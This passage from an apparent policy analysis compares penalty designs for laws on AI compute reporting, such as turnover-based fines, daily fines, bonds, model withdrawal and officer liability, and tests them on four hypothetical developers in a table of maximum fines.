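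Personal liability affects the people who prepare the compute figure. A law could require a senior officer to sign the compute report, with a fine or prison for knowingly signing a false one. The officer could not treat the penalty as a business cost, as a company can, and would probably ask engineers to document the figure.

Proving what the officer who signed a false report knew would be difficult, especially if the error came from how a junior engineer had labelled chip-hours. Careful people might also refuse the job or demand much higher pay. Discounts for self-reporting can also weaken penalties on officers. Angelucci and Han observe that schemes for companies that report themselves often shield the employees involved. A compute law could reduce the company's fine without protecting the officer, but then the officer would have a reason to oppose reporting.

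### Testing the designs on four developers

Suppose four developers each break a safety rule for 60 days and save $16.8 million by doing so:

- A **start-up** has no revenue and spent $500 million on compute.
- A **conglomerate's laboratory** also spent $500 million. It earns $100 million a year, but its parent company owns all of it and has a turnover of $200 billion.
- A **distiller** spent $20 million training a model on the outputs of another company's model, and earns $200 million a year.
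- A **refuser** spent $500 million and won't show the state any records, including its accounts. The state knows only that it had 200,000 chips for 90 days.

The table shows the maximum fine under each design, or the sanction's effect if it isn't a fine. It assumes the law covers all four.

| Design | Start-up | Conglomerate's laboratory | Distiller | Refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of compute cost | $50 million | $50 million | $2 million | No figure |
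| 3% of group turnover | $0 | $6 billion | $6 million | No figure |
| Highest of these or $15 million | $50 million | $6 billion | $15 million | $15 million |
| The same, with a presumed compute cost | $50 million | $6 billion | $15 million | $86.4 million |
| $1 million a day | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million, plus $1 million a day until it supplies records |
| Recovery of costs saved | $16.8 million | $16.8 million | $16.8 million | An estimate from other developers' costs |
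| $50 million bond | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million, already in the state's hands |
| Order to withdraw the model | Delays its first sales | Stops the model's sales | Stops the model's sales | Can last until it supplies records |
| Personal liability for a false report | Applies | Applies | Applies | No signed report to punish |

The start-up is the best case for keeping compute in the formula, but a regulator could have trouble judging its ability to pay. The EPA's model for this needs three to five years of federal tax returns. A two-year-old laboratory wouldn't have that many, and if its returns showed only losses, the regulator would learn little from them about the billions it might have raised from investors. The regulator would do better to look at its bank balances.

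The compute figure hardly affects the maximum penalty for the conglomerate's laboratory as long as the parent's turnover counts. If the parent owned only 30% of the laboratory and did not control it, 3% of the laboratory's own turnover would be $3 million, and the compute share would set the maximum at $50 million. Keeping both bases therefore limits what a company can gain by disputing who controls it. The drawback is that a minor violation could carry a $6 billion maximum, so the law would need lower limits for late filings and similar offences.

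The distiller's case shows why a fixed sum is useful, but the law might not cover this developer at all. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% of peak speed, $20 million buys about 1.2 × 10^25 operations on H100s, well below the usual threshold of 10^26. A law would have to cover distilled models explicitly, as New York's first draft did for those derived from frontier models. The daily fine also suits this developer badly. Over 60 days, it would come to $60 million, while the distiller's sales would be about $33 million. The conglomerate earns that much in about an hour and a half.

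Without a presumed base, a developer that refused to cooperate would face a maximum penalty of $15 million, compared with $50 million if it had cooperated. With the presumption, refusing carries the higher maximum, and the daily fine and the bond add further pressure to cooperate. Personal liability would help only if the law also made a named officer responsible for filing the report.

A law that combined several of these designs would have to say which amounts are added together. Otherwise, the developer that refused could owe $86.4 million for the violation, $60 million in daily fines and $16.8 million in recovered savings, all for the same 60 days. The EPA's approach suggests a reasonable order. The state would recover the gain in every case, then add a penalty for seriousness, capped at the highest of the three amounts, and use daily fines only for continuing duties such as handing over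 records. The recovered gain should not count towards the cap. If it did, a start-up that had provably gained $300 million from a violation would pay at most $50 million and keep the rest.
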